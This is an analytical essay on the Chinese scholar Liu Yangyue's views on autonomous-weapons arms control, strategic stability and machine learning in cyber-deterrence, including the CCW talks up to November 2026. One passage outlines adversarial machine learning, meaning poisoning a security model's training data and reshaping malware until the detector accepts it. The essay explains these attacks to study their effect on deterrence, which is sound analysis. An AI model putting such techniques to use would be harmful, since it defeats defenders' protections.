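# Liu Yangyue on military artificial intelligence, strategic stability and arms control

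## Liu Yangyue's writings and the ideas they rest on

Liu Yangyue (刘杨钺) is a Chinese political scientist at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha who writes on cyberspace, autonomous weapons and international security. Liu has made two arguments about military artificial intelligence (AI). First, Liu thinks a binding treaty is unlikely, and non-binding norms more feasible, for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Second, Liu argues that machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns a task from data, has an ambiguous effect on deterrence in cyberspace because it can help attackers as well as defenders.

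Both arguments belong to a wider debate about whether AI makes war between major powers more likely, and that debate has shifted since Liu entered it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a growing literature on the dangers of bringing AI, particularly large language models, into the nuclear domain. The concerns are that machines will miscalculate or cause accidents, that escalation will bypass the points where a human could have stopped it, and that fighting will move too fast. Liu was writing about an earlier generation of technology, and more about computer networks than nuclear forces.

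### Post and publications

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) profile page *Liu Yangyue* lists Liu as an associate professor in NUDT's College of Humanities and Social Sciences. A fuller biography is at the back of Saalman's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a SIPRI volume of essays on East Asia to which Liu contributed. It also lists a research fellowship in the university's College of International Studies and Cultural Security Studies Group, a doctorate from the City University of Hong Kong, and research interests in internet politics, Asian politics and international relations. No later title was found, but the biography is seven years old and the profile page is undated, so Liu may now hold a higher rank.

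NUDT is a military university. In its introduction to the translated article *Starlink Militarization and Its Impact on Global Strategic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes NUDT as affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Liu's essay in Saalman's volume is not necessarily a statement of Chinese military policy, however. According to a note under the essay, the views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect those of any organization with which Liu is affiliated. The same wording appears under other chapters, including Saalman's own, so it is a standard disclaimer and does not suggest a disagreement between Liu and the university.

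Four of Liu's publications bear on the subject.

| Year | Work | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "International conflict and strategic stability in cyberspace" (网络空间国际冲突与战略稳定性) | *Foreign Affairs Review* (外交评论), pages 106–29 |
| 2017 | Article on network technology and the international system | *Global Review* (国际展望), Shanghai |
| 2019 | "The role of artificial intelligence in cyber-deterrence" | Chapter 3 of Saalman's volume, SIPRI, Stockholm |
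| Undated | "Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance" | Online collection of the Social Sciences Academic Press, Beijing |

Only the 2019 essay is freely available in full and in English, and it is less than four pages long. The press's web page for the article on autonomous weapons, *Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance*, gives an abstract, six section headings and Liu's job title, but no date or journal name. The article mentions the group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. States agreed at the end of 2016 to set up that group, so the article cannot be older than that. The abstract states Liu's conclusions clearly, but much of the evidence for them is in the body of the article. Another contributor to the SIPRI volume cites one page of the 2016 article, on how weak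 states can exploit cyberspace against strong ones.

Web searches in Chinese and English found no further article by Liu on AI between 2020 and 2026, and no English conference paper. Such searches miss much of what Chinese journals print, so a later piece may well exist. Liu's views on AI since the arrival of large language models are unknown for now.

### States and networks: the 2017 article

The article in *Global Review* is about computer networks rather than AI, but it addresses how far a new technology can weaken states' hold on world politics, a question that returns in Liu's later work. Liu asked whether network technology changes the international system's ordering principle, its units, or the distribution of capabilities among them, and concluded that the overall effect is limited because states remain dominant.

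The American theorist Kenneth Waltz used these terms to define the structure of international politics in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The ordering principle is how the parts of a system relate to one another. Inside a country some institutions command and others obey, but between countries nobody has the right to command, a condition Waltz called anarchy. The units are the actors and the functions they perform. Waltz treated states as alike in function because each has to see to its own survival. The distribution of capabilities is how power is spread across the units, for instance whether the system has two great powers or five.

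The continued dominance of states most directly implies that the units, in Waltz's sense, have not changed. Networks have given companies, activists and criminal groups a reach they never had before, but the units would change only if such actors displaced states or took over the work that states do. The ordering principle, anarchy, persists for much the same reason. It ends only when some authority stands above states and can make them obey, and no such authority exists while states remain the dominant actors.

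Networks could also change the distribution of capabilities by moving power from one state to another, even if every non-state actor stayed as weak as before. Waltz counted a large enough shift of that kind as a change of the system, so a finding that networks have limited effect needs separate evidence about power between states. Liu's other writings contain material for both sides. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who wrote chapter 10 of Saalman's volume, cites Liu's 2016 article in a passage on asymmetry. According to that passage, strong countries depend more on high-technology networks and have more to lose, so an equally aggressive attack should do more damage when the weaker side launches it. That would narrow the gap between strong and weak. However, Liu's 2019 essay says that a strategically significant cyberattack requires long preparation, skilled people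 and a stock of software flaws unknown to the defender. Those requirements favour large states with large intelligence services.

In the 2019 essay, Liu also considers the possibility that machine learning will put strategic cyberattacks within reach of individual hackers and small groups. That would weaken one reason for thinking that states stay dominant, so applying the 2017 conclusion to AI requires further argument.

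### Strategic stability, narrow and wide

Strategic stability began as an idea about two nuclear arsenals. Cai traces the usual definition to a 1990 joint statement by the Soviet Union and the United States. Under that definition, the relationship is stable when neither side has a motive to launch a nuclear strike first. The concept combines crisis stability, which is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms race stability, which is the absence of pressure to build more weapons.

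Suppose a country keeps all its missiles at two bases, and its rival knows where they are. A surprise attack might destroy them all, so the country has a reason to fire before it loses them in a crisis, and to build more in calmer times. If the same missiles are on submarines that the rival cannot find, both pressures ease, although the number of weapons has not changed.

SIPRI's definition of strategic stability follows this logic. Saalman takes it from an earlier volume in the series, and it goes back to the arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig. It defines strategic stability as a state of affairs in which countries are confident that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent. The definition covers only threats to the nuclear deterrent, but the means of attack may be nuclear, conventional, cyber or something else. SIPRI also counts early-warning, reconnaissance and command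 systems as parts of a nuclear weapon system. An intrusion that blinds a country's early-warning network therefore falls within the narrow sense of strategic stability, while one that shuts down its banks does not, however much harm it does.

Cai's definition of strategic stability is much broader. Cai reports that Russian experts use the term in two senses. In the narrower sense, strategic forces are roughly equal and neither side seeks a lasting advantage. In the broader sense, political, economic and military measures together make it impossible for either side to launch an offensive. Even the narrower sense differs from SIPRI's, which doesn't require rough equality, since a country with far fewer warheads than its rival can still be confident that enough of them would survive. Cai also cites a joint statement of June 2016 in which China and Russia objected to treating strategic stability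 as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons. From this Cai develops the idea of "complex strategic stability", a comprehensive balance that covers the overall strategic relations between countries and involves many more actors than the two superpowers of the cold war. On this view, AI can disturb stability without involving nuclear weapons, for example by giving a weaker country an asymmetric means of attack.

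Chinese scholars disagree on which sense of "strategic stability" to use. In *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, a Chinese technical expert distinguishes a holistic school from a reductionist one. The reductionist school, which includes the expert and some military scholars, limits the term to low incentives for nuclear attack and arms racing. Its members often take part in nuclear dialogues with other countries but have somewhat narrower academic influence at home. Ding and Jiang (2025) still use the older sense in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of US AI armament on China–US strategic stability"), dividing their whole analysis into crisis stability and arms race stability. They argue that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more tempting and could set off an arms race in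 weapons that are hard to inspect and control. The two NUDT researchers whose article CSIS translated apply the term to outer space, where they expect the Starlink satellite network to intensify rivalry.

The title of Liu's 2016 article links strategic stability to cyberspace. In the 2019 essay, Liu uses the term once, without defining it, when warning that a spread of severe cyberattacks could undermine "strategic stability in cyberspace". This sense is broader than SIPRI's, since the attacks need not threaten a nuclear deterrent, but much narrower than Cai's, which covers relations between countries as a whole. Liu does not use Cai's term "complex strategic stability" in the essay, and Cai's claims about AI and the great powers are not evidence of Liu's views.

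### Two ways to deter an attack

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by shaping what the opponent expects to happen. In the 2019 essay, Liu describes two ways to do this in cyberspace and treats both as ways to make an attacker spend or lose too much. In deterrence by denial, a state strengthens its defences so that an attack will probably fail. In deterrence by punishment, it threatens credible and powerful retaliation.

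A simple calculation shows how the two differ. Let *G* be what the attacker stands to gain, *p* the chance that the attack succeeds, *C* the cost of mounting it, *q* the chance that the victim retaliates and *R* the harm that retaliation would do. An attacker who weighs only these things goes ahead when

*pG* − *C* − *qR* > 0.

For example, an attack might bring a gain of 100 if it succeeds, have an even chance of success, use resources worth 10, and carry a one-in-ten chance of retaliation that does 200 in damage. Its expected value is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20, so the attacker goes ahead. Better defences that halve the chance of success lower the expected value to −5, which deters the attack by denial. If the defences stay the same but the chance of retaliation rises to one in four, the expected value is −10, and the threat of punishment deters the attack.

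Nuclear deterrence has relied mostly on punishment, because no country can count on stopping a large missile attack. Strategic stability in SIPRI's narrow sense is, in effect, each side's confidence that it could still punish the other after being attacked. In cyberspace the victim may not know whom to punish. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack, largely determines *q*, and even a terrible threat deters little if the attacker expects to stay anonymous. Denial doesn't depend on attribution, because a good defence also works against unidentified attackers.

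### Arms control and confidence building

Arms control is the attempt to limit the development, possession or use of weapons by agreement, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. Such limits can support deterrence as well as restrain it. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, the Soviet Union and the United States restricted their missile defences, which left each able to retaliate against the other. Cai regards the American withdrawal from the treaty in 2002 as damaging to the nuclear balance. In cyberspace, where weapons are hard to count, states have tried to limit their use. Another chapter in Saalman's volume cites as an example an information security agreement in which China and Russia agreed not to launch cyberattacks on each other.

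AI is difficult to cover in agreements of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that some activists want to restrict or ban certain AI-enabled weapons, while sceptics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology that comes out of civilian work and has countless civilian uses. Landmines and missiles have no comparable civilian uses. CNAS thinks a ban on all military applications of AI is probably infeasible. That leaves open a ban on a particular kind of weapon, which is what the dispute over autonomous weapons is about.

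Confidence-building measures, such as information exchanges and hotlines, lower the risk that one side will misread the other, but they do not restrict the weapons themselves. Experts at SIPRI's workshops proposed joint table-top exercises and strategic dialogues between China and the United States and between Russia and the United States. Because both relationships were getting worse, they also looked to larger forums such as the United Nations Disarmament Commission. Some Chinese participants suggested the BRICS group or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, but American participants doubted that either could overcome its own political agenda. Saalman notes in the introduction that amid such distrust even these modest steps may not be viable in the short or long term.

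Liu favours "soft law" for autonomous weapons, meaning principles, declarations and codes of conduct without legal force. Soft law lies between a treaty and a confidence-building measure. Like a treaty, such a code can limit what armed forces do with a weapon, but ignoring the code is not in itself a breach of law.

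## Why Liu expected non-binding norms, not a treaty, on autonomous weapons

Expecting that the major powers would not accept much more, Liu argued for soft law. The forecast probably dates from 2018. The article's Chinese title appears to be 全球安全治理视域下的自主武器军备控制, and it was probably published in the Beijing journal 国际安全研究 (*Journal of International Security Studies*). Davis, Boulanin and colleagues record that in 2018 the CCW's group of governmental experts was in its second year and still discussing how to characterise the weapons.

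Liu observes in the abstract that arms control had recently progressed faster for autonomous weapons than in other fields, but expects it to stop short of a "concrete control regime". Liu examines the dispute at the levels of concept, values and security. The abstract includes little of the reasoning at each level, so other authors may reach Liu's conclusions for different reasons.

### The problem of definition

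Liu's conceptual objection is that it is unclear what would be controlled. Proposed definitions of autonomous weapons do differ greatly in scope. In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a broad one that includes any weapon able to select and attack targets by itself. It covers some weapons already in service, which the ICRC considers an advantage because states can test their legal and ethical judgements on real equipment.

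States that own such equipment may see it differently. The United States has presented its Phalanx and Aegis air-defence systems, which use autonomy to support targeting, as models of how people and machines should work together. This example comes from *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023), which compares American, Russian and Chinese practice.

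China's definition is far narrower. According to Bode and colleagues, a position paper that China submitted to the expert group in 2018 listed five essential features of autonomous weapons. Such a weapon carries enough explosive to kill, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the definition excludes a drone that hunts for targets by itself but obeys an abort command, as well as one that nobody can recall but that never learns. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, since it would endanger its owner too, so a ban based on this definition would restrict China very little.

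Much of the vagueness arises because states choose definitions that exclude weapons they own or hope to build. Russia has argued that it is too early to discuss regulation because the weapons lack a common definition, and it also wants existing highly autonomous systems kept out of the debate. Liu treats the conceptual problem separately from the strategic one, but the first largely follows from the second.

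The Japanese arms-control specialist Nishida Michiru argues that control requires states to be able to define the weapon and verify compliance. Verification may be harder. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical from outside, and an owner could install the autonomous software after an inspection. However, states have banned weapons without any inspection system, as in the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which China has cited as the precedent to follow. Armed forces probably had less to lose by giving up blinding lasers than they would by giving up autonomy.

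Drafters can also work around the lack of a single definition. Bode and colleagues describe an ICRC proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target people, and to restrict all others by type of target, duration of use and area. States would still have to argue over what counts as unpredictable, but they would not need to settle where automation ends and autonomy begins. The expert group had written a draft text despite the vague concepts, and by August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of it, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

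### The moral objection

Liu argues that the movement to control autonomous weapons is driven mainly by moral concerns, especially the objection to machines that kill on their own. Such concerns still drive most of the campaign. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Pope Leo XIV has also urged quick action.

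It describes China less well. Bode and colleagues find that Chinese statements acknowledge ethical problems but focus on geopolitical ones, such as the possibility that more advanced countries will use these weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". A state worried about this can support a ban for purely strategic reasons, because the ban would hold back a stronger rival.

Opponents of a ban make moral claims too. The United States argues that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians by making force more accurate, and Russia argues that machines avoid the errors of human operators. Bode and colleagues think Russia's conduct in Ukraine has discredited its version of the argument. In July 2022, for example, Russian officials announced that "high-precision" missiles had hit a meeting of Ukrainian officers in Vinnytsia, but the missiles had struck a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians.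 That is good evidence about Russia's credibility, but it doesn't settle whether an autonomous weapon used more carefully would kill fewer bystanders. While that question is open, moral argument alone is unlikely to persuade a government that wants the weapons anyway.

### Military incentives

Liu makes two claims about security. The first is that other emerging technologies carry the same risks as autonomous weapons. Liu does not explain in the abstract why this should make major powers less willing to accept control, and the inference is questionable. If hypersonic missiles and autonomous drones both shorten the time available for decisions, limiting the drones still removes part of the danger. The claim is more convincing as a point about motivation, since a government may see little reason to give up one technology when others would still carry the same risk.

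The second claim is that the strategic incentives to develop and use the weapons remain high. A rough calculation, which is not Liu's, shows how this interacts with Nishida's requirement of verification. Suppose a state values its own autonomous weapons at 10 and its rival's giving up theirs at 15. If the state expects the rival to comply with probability *v*, joining a treaty and keeping to it is worth

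15*v* − 10,

which is positive only if *v* is above two-thirds. If the state's own weapons are worth 14 to it, *v* has to be above 93 per cent. High military returns therefore demand a degree of confidence in the other side that is very hard to reach when nobody can inspect the software.

The spending and plans that Bode and colleagues describe fit Liu's claim. From 2014 the United States pursued a "Third Offset Strategy", which aimed to preserve American military superiority through autonomy, robotics and AI, and one research programme alone had more than $2 billion in funding. Russia's defence ministry announced a special department for AI in 2022. China has been developing uncrewed combat systems for land, sea and air that need very little human intervention. Bode and colleagues judge that none of the three behaved as though it wanted meaningful international regulation.

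### The Geneva talks up to November 2026

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. The expert group's most tangible early result was a list of 11 Guiding Principles in 2019, which are not legally binding. Its members later agreed to work out elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. States that wanted a treaty and states that did not could both accept that wording.

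Support for negotiations then grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). It also reports that 156 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution that year, which urged the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate passed 70 during a week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined the call. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a UN preparatory committee.

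The decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. Fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had asked for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that they planned 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding instrument. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of one.

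Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed over the last two days. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so the details come from one side of the dispute. By Thursday evening delegates had put the operative parts of a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. During Friday night the supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text on the screen contained no commitment to a treaty, only a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and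 "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

Only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 remained. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement" but concedes that the glass could be half full or half empty.

Liu's prediction about a treaty has held for some eight years. It had no deadline, so it could still prove wrong in 2028 or later, but Liu was right about where the resistance would come from. On the last night, the argument was about whether to negotiate limits at all, and hardly about how to define an autonomous weapon. This suggests that the major powers' incentives matter most of the three obstacles Liu identified.

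The events of the same night cast some doubt on the other half of the forecast, that soft law would be more feasible. If Russia had objected only to legal obligations, it could have accepted the two o'clock text, which left the instrument's legal force open. Russia may have feared that any negotiation would end in a treaty, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Even so, a government that wants to avoid constraints has reason to resist a non-binding prohibition too, because breaking one is still politically damaging. States agree to soft law more easily when it is vague, as the 2019 principles were.

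### A treaty without the major powers

The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. According to Edwards, Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states worldwide that support a binding instrument and only about a dozen that oppose it. Under a different voting rule, the November conference might have ended with a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Bode and colleagues base their reply to pessimism on this point. They agree that the positions of China, Russia and the United States make success in the CCW unlikely, but argue that a group of states could lead a process elsewhere. These states could work through the UN General Assembly, which can decide by a two-thirds majority and produced the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. They could also hold a separate conference of willing states, like those that led to the bans on anti-personnel mines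 and cluster munitions.

The General Assembly route is plausible given the number of votes needed. Two-thirds of the Assembly's 193 members is 129, and fewer votes would be enough if some members abstained or stayed away. The 2025 resolution received 156 votes, but it asked the CCW to finish its work. Some of the governments that voted for it may be unwilling to go around the CCW, particularly if their allies object.

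Bode and colleagues accept that the main developers would probably not sign such a treaty, but think it would still be worth having because it would stigmatise the weapons and give other states a clear standard for human control. Their model is the nuclear ban treaty, which came into force in 2021 without the nuclear powers. Critics of that treaty say it cannot pressure governments that are convinced nuclear weapons are useful, and Liu's point about incentives suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same problem.

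The disagreement is largely about what a treaty is for. If a "concrete control regime" has to restrain the countries that build the most advanced weapons, a treaty without them would not disprove Liu's forecast. But a treaty meant to change what most of the world regards as acceptable could succeed even though Liu is right about the major powers.

Long Kun and Xu Nengwu, also at NUDT, argued in 2020 for steady progress through the CCW. That approach keeps the largest military powers in the talks, which no process outside the CCW can guarantee. Bode and colleagues expect Russia to refuse any forum in which it cannot block proposals. But the CCW can move only as fast as its least willing member, and after November 2026 "steady progress" means two more years of talks with no agreed goal. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

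### China's role

Liu ends the abstract by suggesting that China could play a more positive part in creating norms while protecting its strategic interests. Liu thought soft law more realistic than a binding ban, but China was officially asking for a ban. Bode and colleagues report that in 2016 Chinese diplomats questioned whether existing law was robust enough and proposed a treaty like the one on blinding lasers. In 2021 China again expressed support for an agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons.

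The two positions differ less in practice than they appear to. A binding ban on weapons with all five of China's features would not restrict its present programmes, and neither would most codes of conduct. Bode and colleagues, who attended the expert group's meetings, saw little urgency in the Chinese delegation's pursuit of a treaty and found no public Chinese law against developing autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, Chinese manufacturers were offering loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. Some can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. A more positive role in Liu's sense would have to include some limit that constrained China, but the abstract does not indicate which limit Liu had in mind.

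### Whether soft law has changed conduct

Outside the CCW, the best-known soft law on military AI comes from two initiatives that began in 2023. One is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague, but China did not endorse the "Blueprint for Action" from the second, in Seoul in 2024. The other is a political declaration on military AI and autonomy, launched by the United States, which more than 50 states had joined by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. REAIM is open to all kinds of participants, while some states have tried to exclude civil society groups from sessions of the CCW's expert group. SIPRI suggests that comparing REAIM with the CCW in this way may be unfair, since REAIM has no authority to make law.

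Signatures show that soft law is easier to agree on than a treaty, at least among willing states, but there is little evidence that it has changed what any state does with its weapons. Convincing evidence would be a government altering or cancelling a weapon because of a non-binding text. The American requirement that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force fits the Guiding Principles well, but the Pentagon adopted it in 2012, seven years before the principles existed. American diplomats also describe the phrase as flexible, with no fixed level of judgement for every situation, so a state can honour it without changing anything.

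Bode and colleagues describe a trend in the opposite direction. Operators of modern air-defence systems often choose from a list of targets drawn up by the machine, or have only a short time to veto an attack. As more armed forces adopt such systems, this limited supervision comes to seem normal. Norms are forming, as Liu hoped, but from the way armed forces use their equipment, and declarations that leave "appropriate" control undefined do little to stop them.

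A treaty would not guarantee better conduct. Bode and colleagues doubt that Russia would be committed to a treaty on autonomous weapons even if it joined one, because it has broken earlier agreements, including the CCW itself.

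## How machine learning affects deterrence in cyberspace

States rely more heavily on deterring one another when they cannot agree on binding limits on weapons. In a 2019 essay in Saalman's volume, Liu examines how machine learning affects deterrence in cyberspace. The essay grew out of a workshop that SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations held in Beijing on 6–7 September 2018. Most contributors expanded talks they had given there, so Liu's predictions predate language models that can write and run software by themselves.

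### What Liu expects to change

Liu expects defences to become more adaptive. Malicious software changes quickly, and traditional security tools struggle to detect new versions. A program that has learned from data on earlier attacks can respond to new attacks that resemble them.

Machine learning should also save human labour, for attackers as well as defenders. Liu's example is spear-phishing, which tricks a particular person or organisation into giving away confidential information. Doing this well takes a lot of research on the target, which limits an attacker to a few targets at a time. Automating the research and the writing of messages would remove that limit.

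The third change is better attribution. Learning algorithms could help investigators find evidence of an attacker's real identity, for instance when fragments of code mimic the structure of known malware.

### When deterrence can work

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can deter cyberattacks. According to Liu, supporters of the idea think deterrence is feasible if the defender makes an attack exceptionally costly, by denial or punishment, and accepts that some actors and actions cannot be deterred. The best candidates for deterrence are attacks with severe consequences and a strategic purpose, which states normally plan and carry out.

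The defender must also have a fair idea of who attacked. Liu thinks the strategic context often provides one, and cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. The plant was "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks. According to Shen Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2018), in *网络空间的攻防平衡与网络威慑的构建* ("Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace and a Proposed Model of Cyber Deterrence"), the attacker in such an operation must gather intelligence on a complex industrial control system, find flaws in it, get the weapon into an isolated network and test everything repeatedly, perhaps on centrifuges of its own. Very few organisations can do all that, so there are few suspects.

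Stuxnet is good evidence that a victim can narrow down the suspects, but weaker evidence that deterrence works, because the attack went ahead. Its makers may have expected to stay anonymous, or they may have thought Iran too weak to retaliate seriously, in which case the risk of being identified would have done little to deter them.

### How machine learning could weaken deterrence

If these conditions hold, machine learning could help by strengthening defences and exposing attackers. Liu then describes three problems that could cancel the benefit.

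Attackers can use adversarial machine learning to deceive or corrupt a defensive model. For example, a security program may learn from millions of files that people have labelled safe or malicious. In an attack called poisoning, an attacker slips mislabelled files into that collection, which may teach the program to ignore a certain kind of malware. An attacker can also leave the training data alone and keep altering the malware until the program accepts it. In both cases the program may still catch ordinary malware, so the defender sees no sign of trouble. Liu warns against exaggerated confidence in deterrence by denial, and notes that the model itself gives attackers a new target. Such defences are still useful because attackers must do extra work to fool them. The danger is greatest if the defender trusts the model enough to neglect other safeguards.

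A more serious problem is that machine learning may make an attacker's capability depend less on who the attacker is. Today, an attack that does damage on a national scale requires more preparation, skill and unknown software flaws than individuals can usually muster. Liu expects adaptive programs to take over much of this work. They could find flaws, evade detection and redesign an operation to suit the system they encounter. Individual hackers or small groups could then cause strategic damage.

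That would harm deterrence. More actors could carry out severe attacks, and a sophisticated attack would no longer suggest that a powerful state was responsible. Clues such as language or similarity to past operations would also become less reliable. The victim might not know what the attacker wanted, and so could not tell which threat or concession would stop the attacks.

Liu's essay predicts both that algorithms will find telling similarities between pieces of malware and that these similarities will become weaker evidence for attributing attacks. Both predictions can be true, because a program that recognises an author's style can also help someone else imitate it. Liu does not estimate which effect will be larger.

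The last problem concerns alliances. A defensive model can learn from known threats and generalise to new ones ("supervised" learning), or it can look for suspicious departures from normal behaviour ("unsupervised" learning). Both methods need a lot of data, which gives states a reason to share intelligence with allies. Liu fears that this will deepen existing divisions in cyberspace and make global norms harder to agree. This is plausible, but Liu assumes that governments hold the data. Shen and Jiang point out that private companies control much of a country's network resources, and many conceal attacks even from their own government. A security company with customers in many countries may also see more than an alliance, although governments can restrict what it shares.

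Liu concludes that AI's net effect on cyber-deterrence is unclear, since it could strengthen both offence and defence. Liu ends the essay by calling for more dialogue among AI researchers, strategists and policymakers, but proposes no forum or agenda. Liu also expects rival blocs, which would make such dialogue harder.

### Why attribution decides the outcome

A numerical example, which is not Liu's, shows how machine learning could either strengthen or weaken deterrence overall. An attacker holds back when the expected gain is less than the cost of attacking plus the expected harm from retaliation. In this example, a successful attack gains 100, retaliation does 40 in harm, and the victim retaliates whenever it identifies the attacker. Machine learning improves the defence, which lowers the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.2, but it also cuts the cost of attacking from 20 to 5.

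| Situation | Expected gain | Cost plus expected retaliation | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine learning | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 | Holds back |
| With it, attribution improves | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 5 + 0.6 × 40 = 29 | Holds back |
| With it, attribution worsens | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17 | Attacks |
| Attribution improves, but the attacker fools the defence | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 5 + 0.6 × 40 = 29 | Attacks |

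Before machine learning, the probability of attribution only had to exceed 0.25 to deter this attacker, because the attack was expensive. With machine learning, it has to exceed 0.375, even though the defence has improved, and 0.625 if the attacker also fools the defensive model. Cheaper attacks make deterrence depend more on attribution, and Liu's predictions about attribution conflict.

### Two more optimistic Chinese views

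In chapter 2 of Saalman's volume, Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, is more confident that AI favours the defender. Li argues that complex attacks depend heavily on human planning, while defence depends on processing data quickly, which machines do better. AI would also make attackers less anonymous. Stability would fall if only one cyber power had these advantages, but two rivals that both had them could deter each other.

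The point about dominance follows the logic of missile defence, because a state that can block retaliation has less to fear from starting a conflict. Liu's essay considers how AI might spread to small groups but not this case, in which one state is far ahead of another.

The claim that AI favours defence has held up less well. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose program fails can try again, while a defender whose program wrongly shuts down a hospital network causes the same kind of harm as an attack. The need for human planning limited attacks in 2018, but Liu expected machines to reduce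 that need.

Shen and Jiang, who do not discuss AI, dispute the belief that cyberspace favours attackers so much that deterrence must fail. If that were right, they argue, states would be fighting frequent cyberwars, yet most incidents are crime, espionage and other low-level intrusions. They cite research that found rival states showed restraint between 2001 and 2011. An attack also reveals the flaw it exploits, so the victim can repair it, which makes repeated attacks harder.

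They think a victim can usually tell who launched a large attack. Attackers reuse code and leave traces of their language, and their working hours can reveal their time zone. The difficulty of the operation rules out individuals and many organisations as suspects. Above all, war has a political purpose, and an attacker cannot force a concession while hiding.

AI could make most of these clues less reliable. A program can write in any language and work at any hour, and if it can also do the work of a large team, an attack's difficulty no longer rules out small groups. The argument from political purpose is stronger because it does not depend on technique. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) partly supports it, judging that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals. But the argument applies better to coercion than to sabotage. Whoever built Stuxnet could damage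 centrifuges without announcing a demand, and had good reason to stay hidden.

### Does AI also threaten nuclear stability?

Liu notes that the conditions for attribution matter for civilian and military nuclear infrastructure, but takes no position in the essay on whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. Other Chinese scholars disagree on this question.

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of warfare and its strategic significance"), argue that AI barely affects nuclear stability but strengthens conventional deterrence. They base the nuclear claim on physical limits. An algorithm cannot analyse a signal that no sensor has picked up. Drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened silos, and they would struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels. A limited number of underwater drones could not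 track down every missile submarine in the open ocean. Enough weapons would therefore survive for a country to retaliate.

Jia and Wang's argument about conventional conflict is weaker. They expect AI to help each side destroy the other's command centres, airfields and radars, but to do little to protect its own. They believe both sides will be cautious because each could be ruined. Yet if the side that fires first can cripple its opponent, both have a reason to strike first in a crisis. They suggest that drone swarms could survive a first attack and strike back, which would weaken that incentive, but they present this as a distant possibility. They also acknowledge that a conventional conflict could escalate by accident where nuclear and conventional forces are entangled.

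Jiang Tianjiao was fairly optimistic about cyberspace in 2018, but in 2025 Ding and Jiang saw a greater danger in American military AI. They fear a first strike because AI could help the United States to find China's missile bases and submarines and to improve its own missile defences. They also doubt that commanders would question a machine's advice under time pressure, and cite a team at Carnegie Mellon University that reduced decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The advice may be unreliable, because data for training AI on nuclear decisions are scarce and an enemy could feed it forged radar signals.

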